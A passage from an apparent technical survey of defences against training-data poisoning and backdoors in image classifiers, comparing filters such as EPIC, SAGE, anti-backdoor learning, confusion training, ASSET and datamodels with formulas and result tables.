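Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on transfer learning in an unusual setting, where it appeared to have no drawbacks. They trained the final layer on the full CIFAR-10 training set, which the pretrained network had already seen. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) used 500 images that were new to the network, 50 per class. The attacker poisoned pictures of ships so that the model would misclassify a frog, at a poison rate of 14%. The table shows the attack success rates for an 18-layer network, counting only attacks that succeed without a filter. A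 model trained on clean data was 89.45% accurate.

| Filter | Feature collision | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 15.99% | 95.56% | 48.15% | 87–89% |
| Spectral signatures | 3.57% | 74.44% | 74.32% | 65–84% |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 0% | 0% | 0% | 73–74% |
| De Gaspari and colleagues | 1.19% | 5.56% | 3.33% | 89% |

EPIC stopped every attack but lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points. With 30% medoids, accuracy fell to 16%, little better than guessing among ten classes. When a class has only 50 images, a filter that drops isolated samples at every round can quickly leave too little data for training.

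Deep k-NN probably failed because the poisoned images, about 70 at a rate of 14%, outnumbered the 50 clean frog images that would have to outvote them. In a second series of tests, Deep k-NN generally worked at low poison rates and failed as the rate rose.

The filter that De Gaspari and colleagues propose asks whether a sample has come to resemble another class, which poison must do to be effective. It uses the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of other layers. These outputs form channels, each responding to one kind of pattern across the image. For a sample $x$, the filter records the mean $\mu_l(x)$ and variance $\sigma_l^2(x)$ of every channel at each such layer $l$. It does the same for each class as a whole, using all the samples with that label, poisoned ones included. The distance between a sample and a class $c$ is then

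$$d(x,c)=\sum_l\gamma_l\Bigl[\beta\,\delta\bigl(\mu_l(x),\mu_l(c)\bigr)+(1-\beta)\,\delta\bigl(\sigma_l^2(x),\sigma_l^2(c)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where δ is one minus the cosine similarity of two vectors, $\gamma_l$ weights the layers, and β balances means against variances. The filter removes a sample if the nearest class isn't the one on its label. It needs neither a trusted set nor a poison rate.

Across four network types, the average attack success rate after filtering was 2.90% for feature collision, 4.17% for bullseye polytope and 3.95% for gradient matching. Accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the clean model's. The results were similar when the pretrained network was trained on a different image dataset. De Gaspari and colleagues plotted the distances for 200 poisoned images per attack and found that the ones that looked clean had mostly failed to affect the model.

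All the tests used the same two classes, ships and frogs, which differ in background as well as shape. A filter that compares samples with class averages might do worse on classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs. It also requires a sound pretrained network, so a defender can't use it when training from scratch.

### Examples of the poison itself

SAGE, the filter that Han and colleagues published in 2026, starts with a few samples that an expert has verified as either clean or poisoned. The standard set for CIFAR-10 contains two clean images from each class and two poisoned ones. Training a classifier on 22 images would overfit, so SAGE uses a network trained on another image collection and takes a weighted average:

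$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the representations of sample $i$ and verified sample $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the verified sample is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ controls how much the most similar samples dominate. SAGE removes a sample if its average is at least 0.5.

The tests used CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images and pixel changes of up to 16 levels. The table gives averages over 20 poisoned datasets. Meta-Sift, another filter in the comparison, selects a subset of the data that is meant to be clean.

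| Filter | Bullseye polytope: poison caught | Total removed | Attack success | Gradient matching: poison caught | Total removed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | – | – | 95% |
| Deep k-NN | 176 | 363 | 0% | 39 | 225 | 10% |
| Meta-Sift | 84 | 1,000 | 35% | 51 | 1,000 | 40% |
| EPIC | 481 | 9,237 | 15% | 60 | 20,174 | 5% |
| SAGE | 496 | 832 | 0% | 480 | 897 | 5% |

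The attack success rates for gradient matching may be unreliable because the filtered models were probably trained differently from the unfiltered ones. Deep k-NN removed only 225 of 50,000 images, yet accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%, a larger drop than losing so little data should cause. The difference in training may have weakened the attack too. The counts of removed images don't have this problem.

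Against gradient matching, EPIC removed 20,174 images but only 60 of the 500 poisoned ones, whereas removing the same number at random would catch about 200. This is roughly what Yang and colleagues would predict, because they argue that most of the poisoned images are ineffective and stay in large groups, which EPIC doesn't remove. The attack would still fail if the 60 included nearly all the effective images, but EPIC would still have removed about 20,000 clean images.

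SAGE has the best counts, but it uses information that the other filters lack. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an inspector has to look at about 200 to come across two poisoned ones. An inspector who misses 86% of the poisoned images would need to look at about 1,400 to recognise two. A careful expert should do better but would take longer over each image. SAGE is therefore most useful once a defender has confirmed an attack and wants to find the rest of the poison. SAGE's clean examples also need to cover every class, because choosing them without regard to class made it remove several times as many clean images.

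SAGE was less effective on Tiny ImageNet, an image collection with 200 classes, where it caught 126 of 250 poisoned images and reduced attack success from 30% to 10%. It was also less effective against four clean-label backdoors, which succeeded between 13% and 46% of the time after filtering, compared with 90% to 94% without it.

### Attackers who know the filter

EPIC and SAGE rely on opposite assumptions about how poisoned samples relate to one another. EPIC misses effective poisoned samples if they form groups, but Yang and colleagues argue that producing such groups would take too much computation and might weaken the attack. SAGE could miss poisoned samples that are too varied to resemble the verified examples, though Han and colleagues expect that this variety would make each poisoned image less effective. Neither paper tests its argument with an adaptive attack.

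Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, did run such tests, on a filter for image-text pairs. They reason that a small amount of poison can redirect a model only if many samples push it in the same direction, and that this repetition should leave traces even when every pair looks plausible. For example, an attacker might attach the same phrase to pictures that have little in common. A text encoder would then give the captions similar representations, while an image encoder would give the pictures very different ones.

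TraceGuard measures six such traces with publicly available encoders, without training the model it protects. One is the average similarity between a sample's caption and the captions of the $k$ most similar pictures. Another is how much that similarity rises when the filter deletes a short phrase from the caption. TraceGuard ranks all the samples by several combinations of these measures and looks for samples near the top of more than one ranking. It then sets how much data to remove, so the defender doesn't have to supply a poison rate.

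Across 19 combinations of attack and training task, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of these combinations, the attack's measured effect after training was at most 1%. When Li and colleagues gave the attacker complete knowledge of the filter, some attacks escaped detection. TraceGuard also removed data from collections that contained no poison.

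## Filters that watch losses during training

A neural network learns some samples sooner than others, and a defender who controls the training run can record how quickly each sample's loss falls. The usual loss for a classifier is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the sample's label. The loss is about 2.3 when the network gives ten classes equal probability, and it approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1.

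Mislabelled pictures tend to keep a high loss early in training, because their labels contradict what the network is learning from thousands of correct ones. Pictures with a backdoor trigger often have a low loss early on, because the trigger always comes with the same label, which can make it the easiest pattern in the dataset to learn. A filter that looks for the wrong signal will keep the poisoned pictures and discard clean ones.

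### Two loss curves

Suppose 500 of 10,000 training pictures carry a trigger. The table gives invented average losses for the two groups.

| Passes through the data | Clean pictures | Backdoor pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 0.02 |
| 60 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

If individual losses stay close to these averages, dropping the 5% of pictures with the highest loss after five passes removes 500 clean pictures and no poisoned ones. The poison rate rises from 5% to 5.3%, and a network retrained on the remaining pictures learns the same backdoor. Dropping the 5% with the lowest loss instead would remove all the poison.

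Now suppose the 500 bad pictures are mislabelled and still have a loss of about 2.5 after five passes. Dropping the 500 pictures with the highest losses removes them, while dropping the 500 with the lowest losses removes the clean pictures that the network has learned best. By the sixtieth pass, however, a large network may have memorised nearly everything, including the wrong labels, so that the losses no longer separate bad pictures from clean ones.

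### Trimming extended to neural networks

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, apply much the same loop as TRIM to neural networks. In each round, they keep a fixed share of the samples, choosing those with the lowest losses, and train from new random parameters, which makes the loop less likely to get stuck on a bad subset. They stop the first few rounds early, before the network has time to memorise bad samples.

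Their proof covers simpler models, in which the prediction depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. This resembles training only the last layer of a network. The attacker may corrupt the observed values but not the features, and every sufficiently large subset of samples must be enough to pin down the weights. The share kept must be smaller than the true clean share, which must itself exceed some threshold. For a linear model with enough samples, the distance to the true parameters then shrinks in each round according to

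$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta_{\mathrm{true}}\rVert\;\le\;\kappa\,\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{\mathrm{true}}\rVert+(\text{terms that grow with the noise}),\qquad \kappa\le\tfrac12$$

Each round at least halves the error when there is no noise, but noise can leave some error however large the dataset is. The proof does not cover backdoors because the trigger changes the features.

The loop worked well against wrong labels in CIFAR-10. In the table, random errors change a label to any other class, while systematic errors give all the mislabelled samples of a class the same wrong label. The last column shows the accuracy of a network trained only on the correctly labelled samples.

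| Type of error | Correct labels | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, trimmed | Accuracy, clean samples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70% | 73.60% | 88.23% | 90.72% |
| Random | 30% | 49.58% | 64.74% | 85.78% |
| Systematic | 70% | 73.47% | 87.08% | 90.72% |
| Systematic | 60% | 62.03% | 81.01% | 90.14% |

These tests set the share kept to five percentage points below the true clean share, which a real defender would have to guess.

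Shen and Sanghavi also tested a backdoor, adding 250 watermarked pictures to CIFAR-10 and keeping the 98% of samples with the lowest loss. Across four poisoned datasets, attack success fell from 96.3–98.1% to 0.1–1.3%, and ordinary accuracy barely changed. Unlike in the invented example, dropping high-loss samples removed the backdoor. In their training run, the network was less accurate on the poisoned pictures than on the clean ones during the early passes.

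### Backdoors that the network learns first

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, saw the reverse. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine backdoor attacks, and each time the average loss fell faster on the poisoned pictures than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the poisoned loss was almost zero after two passes through the training data. The loss generally fell faster for more successful attacks.

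Li and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier result to Shen and Sanghavi having tested only simple triggers. That explanation is weak, since Li and colleagues' own simple trigger was among those the network learned quickly. The poison rate seems a better explanation, because Li and colleagues used twenty times as many poisoned pictures and found that the loss on poison fell more slowly at lower rates. But the poison rate can't be the whole explanation either. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, used low losses to catch 18 of 25 pictures with a simple trigger in CIFAR-10, a poison rate of only 0.05%. The triggers and training settings also differed between the studies, so the cause remains unclear, and a defender can't assume that every backdoor produces low losses.

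Clean-label poison made by gradient matching may not have high losses. Yang and colleagues, who designed EPIC, found that the images that made the attack work lay inside their own class, inside the target's class or on the boundary, depending on the stage of training.

Anti-backdoor learning uses the low-loss signal in four stages:

1. For the first 20 passes, train with a modified loss that stops samples from settling below a threshold γ of 0.5.
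2. Set aside the 1% of samples with the lowest losses.
3. Train normally for 60 passes on all the data, poison included.
4. For the last 20 passes, lower the loss on the main part of the data while raising it on the isolated 1%.

If $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss of sample $i$, stage 1 minimises the average of

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell_i-\gamma)\,\ell_i$$

Training is ordinary above the threshold, but below it the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. The losses of clean samples end up hovering around 0.5, while those of backdoor samples fall so fast that many get well below it. Against a simple trigger on CIFAR-10, the modification raised the share of isolated samples that were poisoned from 26% to 100%.

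Stage 4 minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{rest}}|}\sum_{i\in D_{\mathrm{rest}}}\ell_i\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{iso}}|}\sum_{i\in D_{\mathrm{iso}}}\ell_i$$

where $D_{\mathrm{iso}}$ is the isolated 1% and $D_{\mathrm{rest}}$ is everything else. At a poison rate of 10%, the isolated samples include at most a tenth of the poison, so as a filter the method has a detection rate of 10% at best. It depends on the unlearning in stage 4, which weakens the link between the trigger and the label for every sample that carries the trigger. When Li and colleagues instead deleted the isolated 1% and retrained, the simple trigger still worked 100% of the time. With unlearning, it worked 3.04% of the time.

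The main tests used a poison rate of 10%, and the table shows averages over the attacks on each dataset. The last column comes from training on unpoisoned data, first normally and then with the defence.

| Dataset | Attacks | Attack success | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unpoisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.73% → 7.69% | 83.55% → 84.76% | 89.12% → 88.41% |
| German traffic signs | 5 | 99.38% → 7.27% | 96.80% → 95.25% | 97.87% → 96.41% |
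| ImageNet, 12 classes | 4 | 99.63% → 6.00% | 85.53% → 86.87% | 89.93% → 88.31% |

The defence was weaker against some attacks than the averages suggest. An attack whose trigger combines features of existing classes still succeeded 29.81% of the time on CIFAR-10, and one that blends a pattern into the whole picture succeeded 24.59% of the time on traffic signs. Li and colleagues suspect that blended triggers are hard to isolate because clean pictures can contain similar patterns. At a poison rate of 1%, none of the six attacks they tried on CIFAR-10 succeeded more than 13.4% of the time after the defence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack could try to keep its samples' losses above the threshold, but they did not test one.

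### Confusion training

The speed at which a network learns the poison is partly up to the attacker. A defender with a trusted set can interfere with training so that the two groups behave differently. Confusion training, the method that Qi and colleagues propose, does this by making the network forget what ordinary pictures look like:

1. Train a network normally on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor.
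2. Continue training on two batches at a time, one from the suspect data and one from the trusted set. Give the trusted pictures random wrong labels, and change these labels at every step so that the network can't memorise them.
3. Flag every suspect sample whose label the network still predicts.

The loss in step 2 is

$$\frac{\ell(\text{suspect batch})+(\lambda-1)\,\ell(\text{trusted batch, wrong labels})}{\lambda}$$

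with λ above 2, so the wrong labels outweigh the suspect data. The network can no longer connect wheels with "truck", but no trusted picture contains the trigger, and the link between the trigger and its label survives.

Qi and colleagues repeat the procedure, each time dropping the samples with the highest losses. This raises the proportion of poisoned samples in the remaining data, which strengthens the backdoor and weakens the ordinary patterns. They also restrict the final search to classes that look attacked, which lowers the false alarm rate. The trusted pictures don't need correct labels, because the network from step 1 can label them well enough.

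Against each of 11 backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, confusion training caught at least 96.0% of the poisoned samples on average, with a false alarm rate of at most 3.5%. Across nine attacks on traffic sign images, its lowest detection rate was 94.2%, while SPECTRE caught no poisoned samples in four of the nine. On unpoisoned data, confusion training flagged 2.2% of CIFAR-10 and 3.3% of the traffic sign images.

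### ASSET

ASSET, the filter that Pan and colleagues propose, pulls the network in opposite directions on the trusted and suspect data. If $V$ is the variance of the scores the network gives to the different classes, the basic version solves

$$\min_\theta\left[\frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x\in D_b}V\bigl(f(x,\theta)\bigr)-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}V\bigl(f(x,\theta)\bigr)\right]$$

where $D_b$ is the trusted set and $D$ the suspect data. The first term teaches the network to give every class about the same score on trusted pictures. The second pushes its scores on suspect pictures apart. For clean suspect pictures the two effects roughly cancel, because they resemble the trusted ones. Nothing offsets the second effect on the poison, so its variance ends up high. When the suspect data has labels, ASSET uses the ordinary classification loss in the second term.

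The basic version struggles when poison is rare, since few poisoned samples appear in each batch, and when the network learns the backdoor slowly. ASSET therefore adds an inner step in which a small second network learns to tell each suspect batch from trusted samples, using the outputs of a model already trained on the poison. Only the samples it scores as most suspicious go into the second term. To choose the final cut-off, ASSET sets aside the half of the samples with the highest losses, fits a bell curve to the other half, and flags every sample whose loss is too high for that curve. This works only if poison makes up no more than half the data, but it needs no estimate of the poison rate.

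Pan and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 trusted images for confusion training and ASSET. They used anti-backdoor learning only as a filter, removing low-loss samples and skipping the unlearning stage. Each filter's column gives the share of poison caught, then the attack success rate after retraining.

| Attack | Poison rate | Attack success, no filter | Low-loss filter | Confusion training | ASSET |
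|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 5% | 96.5% | 85.4%; 88.6% | 99.0%; 3.4% | 99.5%; 2.7% |
| Blended image | 5% | 94.9% | 93.4%; 94.2% | 98.1%; 31.3% | 100%; 0.4% |
| Slight warping | 10% | 99.4% | 28.1%; 90.2% | 95.8%; 0.5% | 90.7%; 1.9% |
| Invisible trigger, different in each image | 1% | 92.6% | 55.2%; 30.6% | 96.6%; 1.1% | 95.6%; 1.6% |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label) | 1% | 76.7% | 73.4%; 7.6% | 95.2%; 2.2% | 96.6%; 1.1% |
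| Narcissus (clean-label) | 0.05% | 99.7% | 0%; 99.3% | 0%; 100% | 92.0%; 9.7% |

The low-loss filter caught 93.4% of the blended poison, yet the attack worked almost as well as before, which again shows how much anti-backdoor learning depends on unlearning. The Narcissus attack needs only 25 poisoned images, and its trigger consists of features typical of the target class. When confusion training breaks the link between ordinary features and labels, it probably also breaks the link between the trigger and the target label.

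Confusion training also failed at high poison rates. In the blended attack, it missed 3,659 of 10,000 poisoned images at a 20% poison rate and all 25,000 at 50%, while ASSET missed 13 at 20% and 8 at 50%. Pan and colleagues suggest that confusion training's settings were tuned for lower rates. They designed ASSET, so the comparison may favor it, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

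ASSET doesn't need labels, so it can also filter the unlabelled pictures used to pretrain a network. Across three attacks on such data, it caught an average of 95.0% of the poisoned samples, while the best of five adapted filters caught 25.7%.

### When the trusted set isn't clean

Both methods should fail in a similar way if the trusted set contains the trigger. Confusion training would attach random labels to the trigger, and the network would stop connecting it with the attacker's label. ASSET would flatten its scores on the trigger, and the poison would behave like clean data. The number of poisoned pictures needed to cause this failure presumably depends on the attack.

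A defender can easily contaminate the trusted set by accident. Drawing 1,000 pictures at random from a training set with 1% poison will yield about ten poisoned ones, and people often overlook clean-label poison. Pan and colleagues drew their trusted pictures from CIFAR-10's test set, which is clean and closely matches the training data. A defender who collects new photographs avoids the attacker's poison, but the photographs may match the training data less closely.

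### Rare but legitimate samples

Networks tend to learn rare samples late because few others resemble them. If the earlier example included 100 clean pictures of cars in deep snow, their loss might still be 2.2 after five passes, and a rule that drops high-loss samples would remove them first. Removing too much data can also lower accuracy more than leaving the errors in, as Shen and Sanghavi found on a small set of handwritten digits with 10% systematic label errors. Accuracy was 92.35% with no filter, 92.68% when they kept 85% of the data, and 90.62% when they kept 75%.

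Anti-backdoor learning is more likely to spare the snow pictures, but it puts the easiest clean samples at risk, such as near-duplicates or pictures from a website that stamps its logo on only one kind of product. On unpoisoned data, the isolated 1% is all clean samples, and the last stage trains the network to get them wrong. This may explain some of the 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points of accuracy lost in those tests.

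Confusion training and ASSET may mistake a rare group of clean samples for poison unless the trusted set represents it. If the group has 100 pictures in a dataset of 50,000, a trusted set of 1,000 drawn from the same distribution would include two from the group on average, and about 13% of such sets would include none. The model would then still largely associate the group with its label after confusion training, and ASSET would have few or no trusted examples to offset the push on the group's scores, so either method could flag the whole group. Removing the group would barely change average accuracy, so a defender would have to check the flagged samples or test the group separately to notice.

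## Tracing a model's behaviour back to training samples

A poisoned sample can have an ordinary representation and loss, but it has to change the trained model or the attack fails. Some methods therefore measure that change directly. The simplest way is to train the model with and without the sample and compare the results. This takes a lot of computing, so most later methods test samples in groups or estimate the outcome without retraining.

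### Rejection on negative impact

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) proposed this comparison to protect SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from incoming mail. The attacker in the paper, like the one in NIST's example, fills spam with ordinary words, using an entire dictionary. Adding 101 such emails to 10,000 normal ones made SpamBayes useless.

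The defence, called rejection on negative impact, tests each new email before SpamBayes learns from it:

1. Draw a training set of 20 emails and a validation set of 50, each half spam.
2. Train SpamBayes on the 20 emails, then on the same 20 plus the email under test.
3. Compare the errors on the validation set.
4. Do this for five random draws, and reject the email if adding it does a lot of harm.

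The training set is small because one email among 10,000 would barely change the result. The test greatly reduced the effect of the dictionary attack, in which each email has an unusually large influence. When the attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the other emails combined.

Nelson and colleagues also describe an attack on a single future email. A contractor could send spam full of a competitor's name and product names, so that the competitor's bid ends up in the spam folder. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email could change its classification 60% of the time. Rejection on negative impact would probably miss this attack, because few validation emails contain those words. It also misses poisoned samples that are harmful only in combination, and in the 2018 regression tests the model performed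 worse with it than with no defence.

### Testing a whole source at once

Poison often arrives through a few accounts or devices. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, use this fact to test samples in groups. Their 2017 method needs a reliable record of where each sample came from and a trusted set:

1. Group the untrusted samples by source, such as the sensor or credit card account that supplied them.
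2. For each source, train one model on all the remaining untrusted data and another without that source.
3. If the model without the source is more accurate on the trusted set, remove the source permanently.

A group of samples has a larger effect than a single sample, so its effect is easier to measure. The defender also trains about one extra model per source instead of at least one per sample.

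The researchers simulated devices that each contribute either only clean samples or only poisoned ones. They compared their method with a calibrated version of rejection on negative impact. The table shows accuracy on a two-class problem with 50 samples per device, where guessing would give 50%.

| Devices compromised | Clean data only | No filter | Single-sample test | Source test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
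| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |

The source test helped most when there was a lot of poison. With 10% of devices compromised, it did worse than using no filter. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that wrongly rejecting a large group can do serious harm, and their rule makes this mistake easy because it removes a source whenever doing so improves accuracy, even slightly. In another test on the same problem, with 1,000 training samples, the method needed at least 120 trusted samples to do better than using no filter and about 280 to come close to perfect detection.

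A second version works without a trusted set. It splits each source's samples between training data and evaluation data, and when testing a source it removes that source's samples from both. A simulation shows why both removals are necessary. Removing a poisoned source from only the training data moved the boundary between two classes from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the correct value of 0. But measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the source's wrong labels were still in the evaluation data. When the source's samples were removed from the evaluation data too, measured accuracy rose to 93%.

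Both versions struggle if an attacker controls several sources, because the others can still do the same damage when one is removed, which masks that source's effect. Baracaldo and colleagues leave collusion between sources to future work. An attack that targets one chosen input could also get past either version, because it barely changes accuracy.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a sample without retraining. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on training sample $i$, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss on the output under investigation. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves around the trained parameters $\hat\theta$. For a training set of $N$ samples, removing sample $i$ changes the parameters and the loss on that output by about

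$$\theta_{(i)}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1N H^{-1}g_i,\qquad \ell_t(\theta_{(i)})-\ell_t(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1N\,g_t^\top H^{-1}g_i$$

At the end of training, the samples' gradients cancel out. Removing sample $i$ leaves a small imbalance of $-g_i/N$, and $H^{-1}$ converts this into the step that restores the balance. If the second quantity is large and positive, removing the sample would make the model less likely to produce that output. To investigate a wrong answer, the defender calculates $\ell_t$ with the wrong label and looks for the samples with the highest scores.

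The approximation assumes that removing a sample leaves the curvature unchanged, which is a poor assumption for the samples that matter most. In the six-point regression example, the line fitted to all the points predicts 1.64 at x = 10. The influence function estimates that removing the poisoned point at (10,0) would raise this prediction by 1.37, but refitting without the point raises it by 8.36, to the correct value of 10. For least squares, the estimate is the true change multiplied by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is the point's leverage, here 0.84. Cook's distance includes the exact correction, but there is no similarly simple formula for neural networks.

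Neural networks also make $H$ enormous, since it has a row and a column for every parameter. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) used influence functions to trace a simple backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network, with precision and recall both below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards. Shan and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to poisoned samples working as a group, so that each one contributes little by itself.

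### Datamodels

Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, use regression to measure the effect of samples across many different training sets:

1. Draw a random subset of the training data, for example half of it, and train a network on that subset.
2. Record the network's output on the input of interest.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which samples were in the subset.

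Each training sample becomes a feature, equal to 1 if the sample was in the subset and 0 if not. In the notation of Khaddaj and colleagues, $f(z;S')$ is the output on input $z$ after training on subset $S'$, and the regression finds weights $w_z$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z;S')]\approx \mathbf 1_{S'}^\top w_z$$

where $\mathbf 1_{S'}$ is the list of ones and zeros. The coefficient of a sample estimates how much its presence raises the output, averaged over the random subsets. For classifiers, the output is usually the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

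Regression on random subsets can detect duplicate poisoned samples that removing one sample at a time would miss. Suppose that the training set contains two identical poisoned samples, and that the network gives the attacker's label a score of 0.9 on the target if either copy is present and 0.1 otherwise. Removing one copy from the full dataset changes nothing because the other remains, so both look harmless. If each copy is instead included in a random half of the subsets, independently of the other, the score is always 0.9 when the first copy is present. When the first copy is absent, the score averages 0.5, because the second is present half the time. The regression therefore gives each copy a coefficient of 0.4, and the fitted equation is 0.3 + 0.4*a* + 0.4*b*, where *a* and *b* are 1 if the corresponding copy is present and 0 otherwise.

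| Copies in the training subset | True score | Score from the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| One | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The regression is wrong by 0.2 in every row because no straight-line formula fits an either-or effect. It still identifies both samples, and it correctly predicts that removing both would lower the score by 0.8.

This works less well as the number of copies grows. One copy makes a difference only if the subset contains none of the others. If each subset includes a share $q$ of the data and there are $m$ copies, the coefficient of each is about

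$$0.8\,(1-q)^{m-1}$$

With ten copies and $q=0.5$, the coefficient is 0.0016, which would be very hard to distinguish from noise. Using smaller subsets, with $q=0.3$, raises it to 0.032, about twenty times as large.

Datamodels also take a lot of computing. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the regression has 50,000 coefficients, and ordinary least squares needs at least that many trained networks to determine them. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each attack they studied. At one minute per network, that would take one graphics card 69 days.

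TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues published in 2023, is a cheaper estimate that requires only a small number of trained networks. It treats a trained network as a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output with respect to the parameters. Random projection shrinks each gradient to a manageable vector $\phi$. If $\Phi$ is the matrix of these vectors for all the training samples, and $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label of sample $i$, the effect of sample $i$ on target $t$ is about

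$$\phi_t^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

TRAK averages this calculation over several networks. The formula resembles the one for linear regression, with the first part corresponding to an entry of the hat matrix and $1-p_i$ to the residual. Like an influence function, TRAK relies on gradients at trained parameters, so it is less reliable when removing a sample would change the network substantially.

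### Using datamodels to find backdoors

A backdoor defender usually has no bad output to investigate. Khaddaj and colleagues work without one by calculating a datamodel for every training image, which shows how much each image affects the network's output on every other image. Images with the same trigger should have large positive effects on one another, because each helps the network learn to link the trigger to the attacker's label.

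They formalise this through the strength of a feature. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output on images with feature $\phi$ when the training subset contains exactly $k$ such images. (Here $\phi$ is a feature such as "contains a hat", not a gradient.) The strength at $k$ is

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

As explained earlier, they assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let the columns of $W$ be the datamodel weights, and let $v$ mark a group of $p$ images with ones and the rest with zeros. The filter then looks for the group that maximises

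$$\Bigl(\tfrac1p\,v-\tfrac1{N-p}(\mathbf 1-v)\Bigr)^{\!\top}W\,v$$

For each image in the group, this compares the average effect of the group's members with the average effect of all other images, then adds up the differences. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best group is exactly the set of poisoned images if the trigger is the strongest feature by a sufficient margin and the datamodels are accurate enough.

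The proof assumes that the defender knows $p$ and can find the best group. Neither assumption is realistic. Even a simplified version of the search took commercial software several days. The working filter therefore tries several group sizes. For each size, it starts from 1,000 random groups and improves them by swapping images in and out. Images that appear in many of the resulting groups get high scores, and the filter removes the 10% of images with the highest scores.

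Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight combinations of attack and poison rate on CIFAR-10. The table covers four of them and gives the retrained model's accuracy on test images that carry the trigger, so a higher figure means a weaker backdoor. Inverse self-paced learning is a 2021 filter that assumes that poisoned samples never improve the model's performance on clean data.

| Attack | Poison rate | No filter | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Inverse self-paced learning | Datamodels |
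|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| False labels | 5% | 10.7% | 13.3% | Not tested | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, simpler version | 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The datamodel filter was the only one that worked in all eight tests, keeping accuracy on triggered images above 83%. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six of them. The datamodel filter also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points and requires a great deal of computation, so its main advantage is consistency.

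The weakness in the example with ten copies also appeared in a test. Another attack with false labels poisoned 5% of the training set, or about 2,500 images, so a random half of the set contained about 1,250. One more or one fewer made no difference to the network, so the measured strength of the trigger was practically zero. Even when Khaddaj and colleagues calculated the strength from the true list of poisoned images, a random poisoned image ranked above a random clean one only 60.9% of the time. With subsets of 30%, the figure rose to 99.3%. The researchers noticed the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender without that knowledge would have to try several subset sizes, training another set of networks for each.

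### Why effect alone can't reveal an attack

Even a perfect measurement of every sample's effect wouldn't show which samples an attacker had planted. As Khaddaj and colleagues' hat experiment suggests, if many of the cats in a training set wear hats, an attacker may have added them, or the photographs may have come from a website where people dress up their cats. If both sources would produce the same dataset, any filter must give the same result in either case, so it will be wrong in one of them.

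Classical robust statistics avoids the problem by assuming that clean data follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve, and treating anything inconsistent with it as suspect. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable description of natural images. Besides the tennis ball, they cite earlier work on another naturally occurring trigger, in which adding deer antlers to other CIFAR-10 images made networks more likely to classify them as deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports a small patch that works as a trigger in a standard, unpoisoned image network.

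How much a trigger's origin matters depends on the defender's purpose. A defender who wants a robust model has reason to deal with any strong trigger, wherever it came from, though removing natural samples may reduce accuracy. Identifying an attacker requires evidence from outside the images, such as a record of who supplied them. A known failure of the model also provides outside evidence.

### Tracing a known failure

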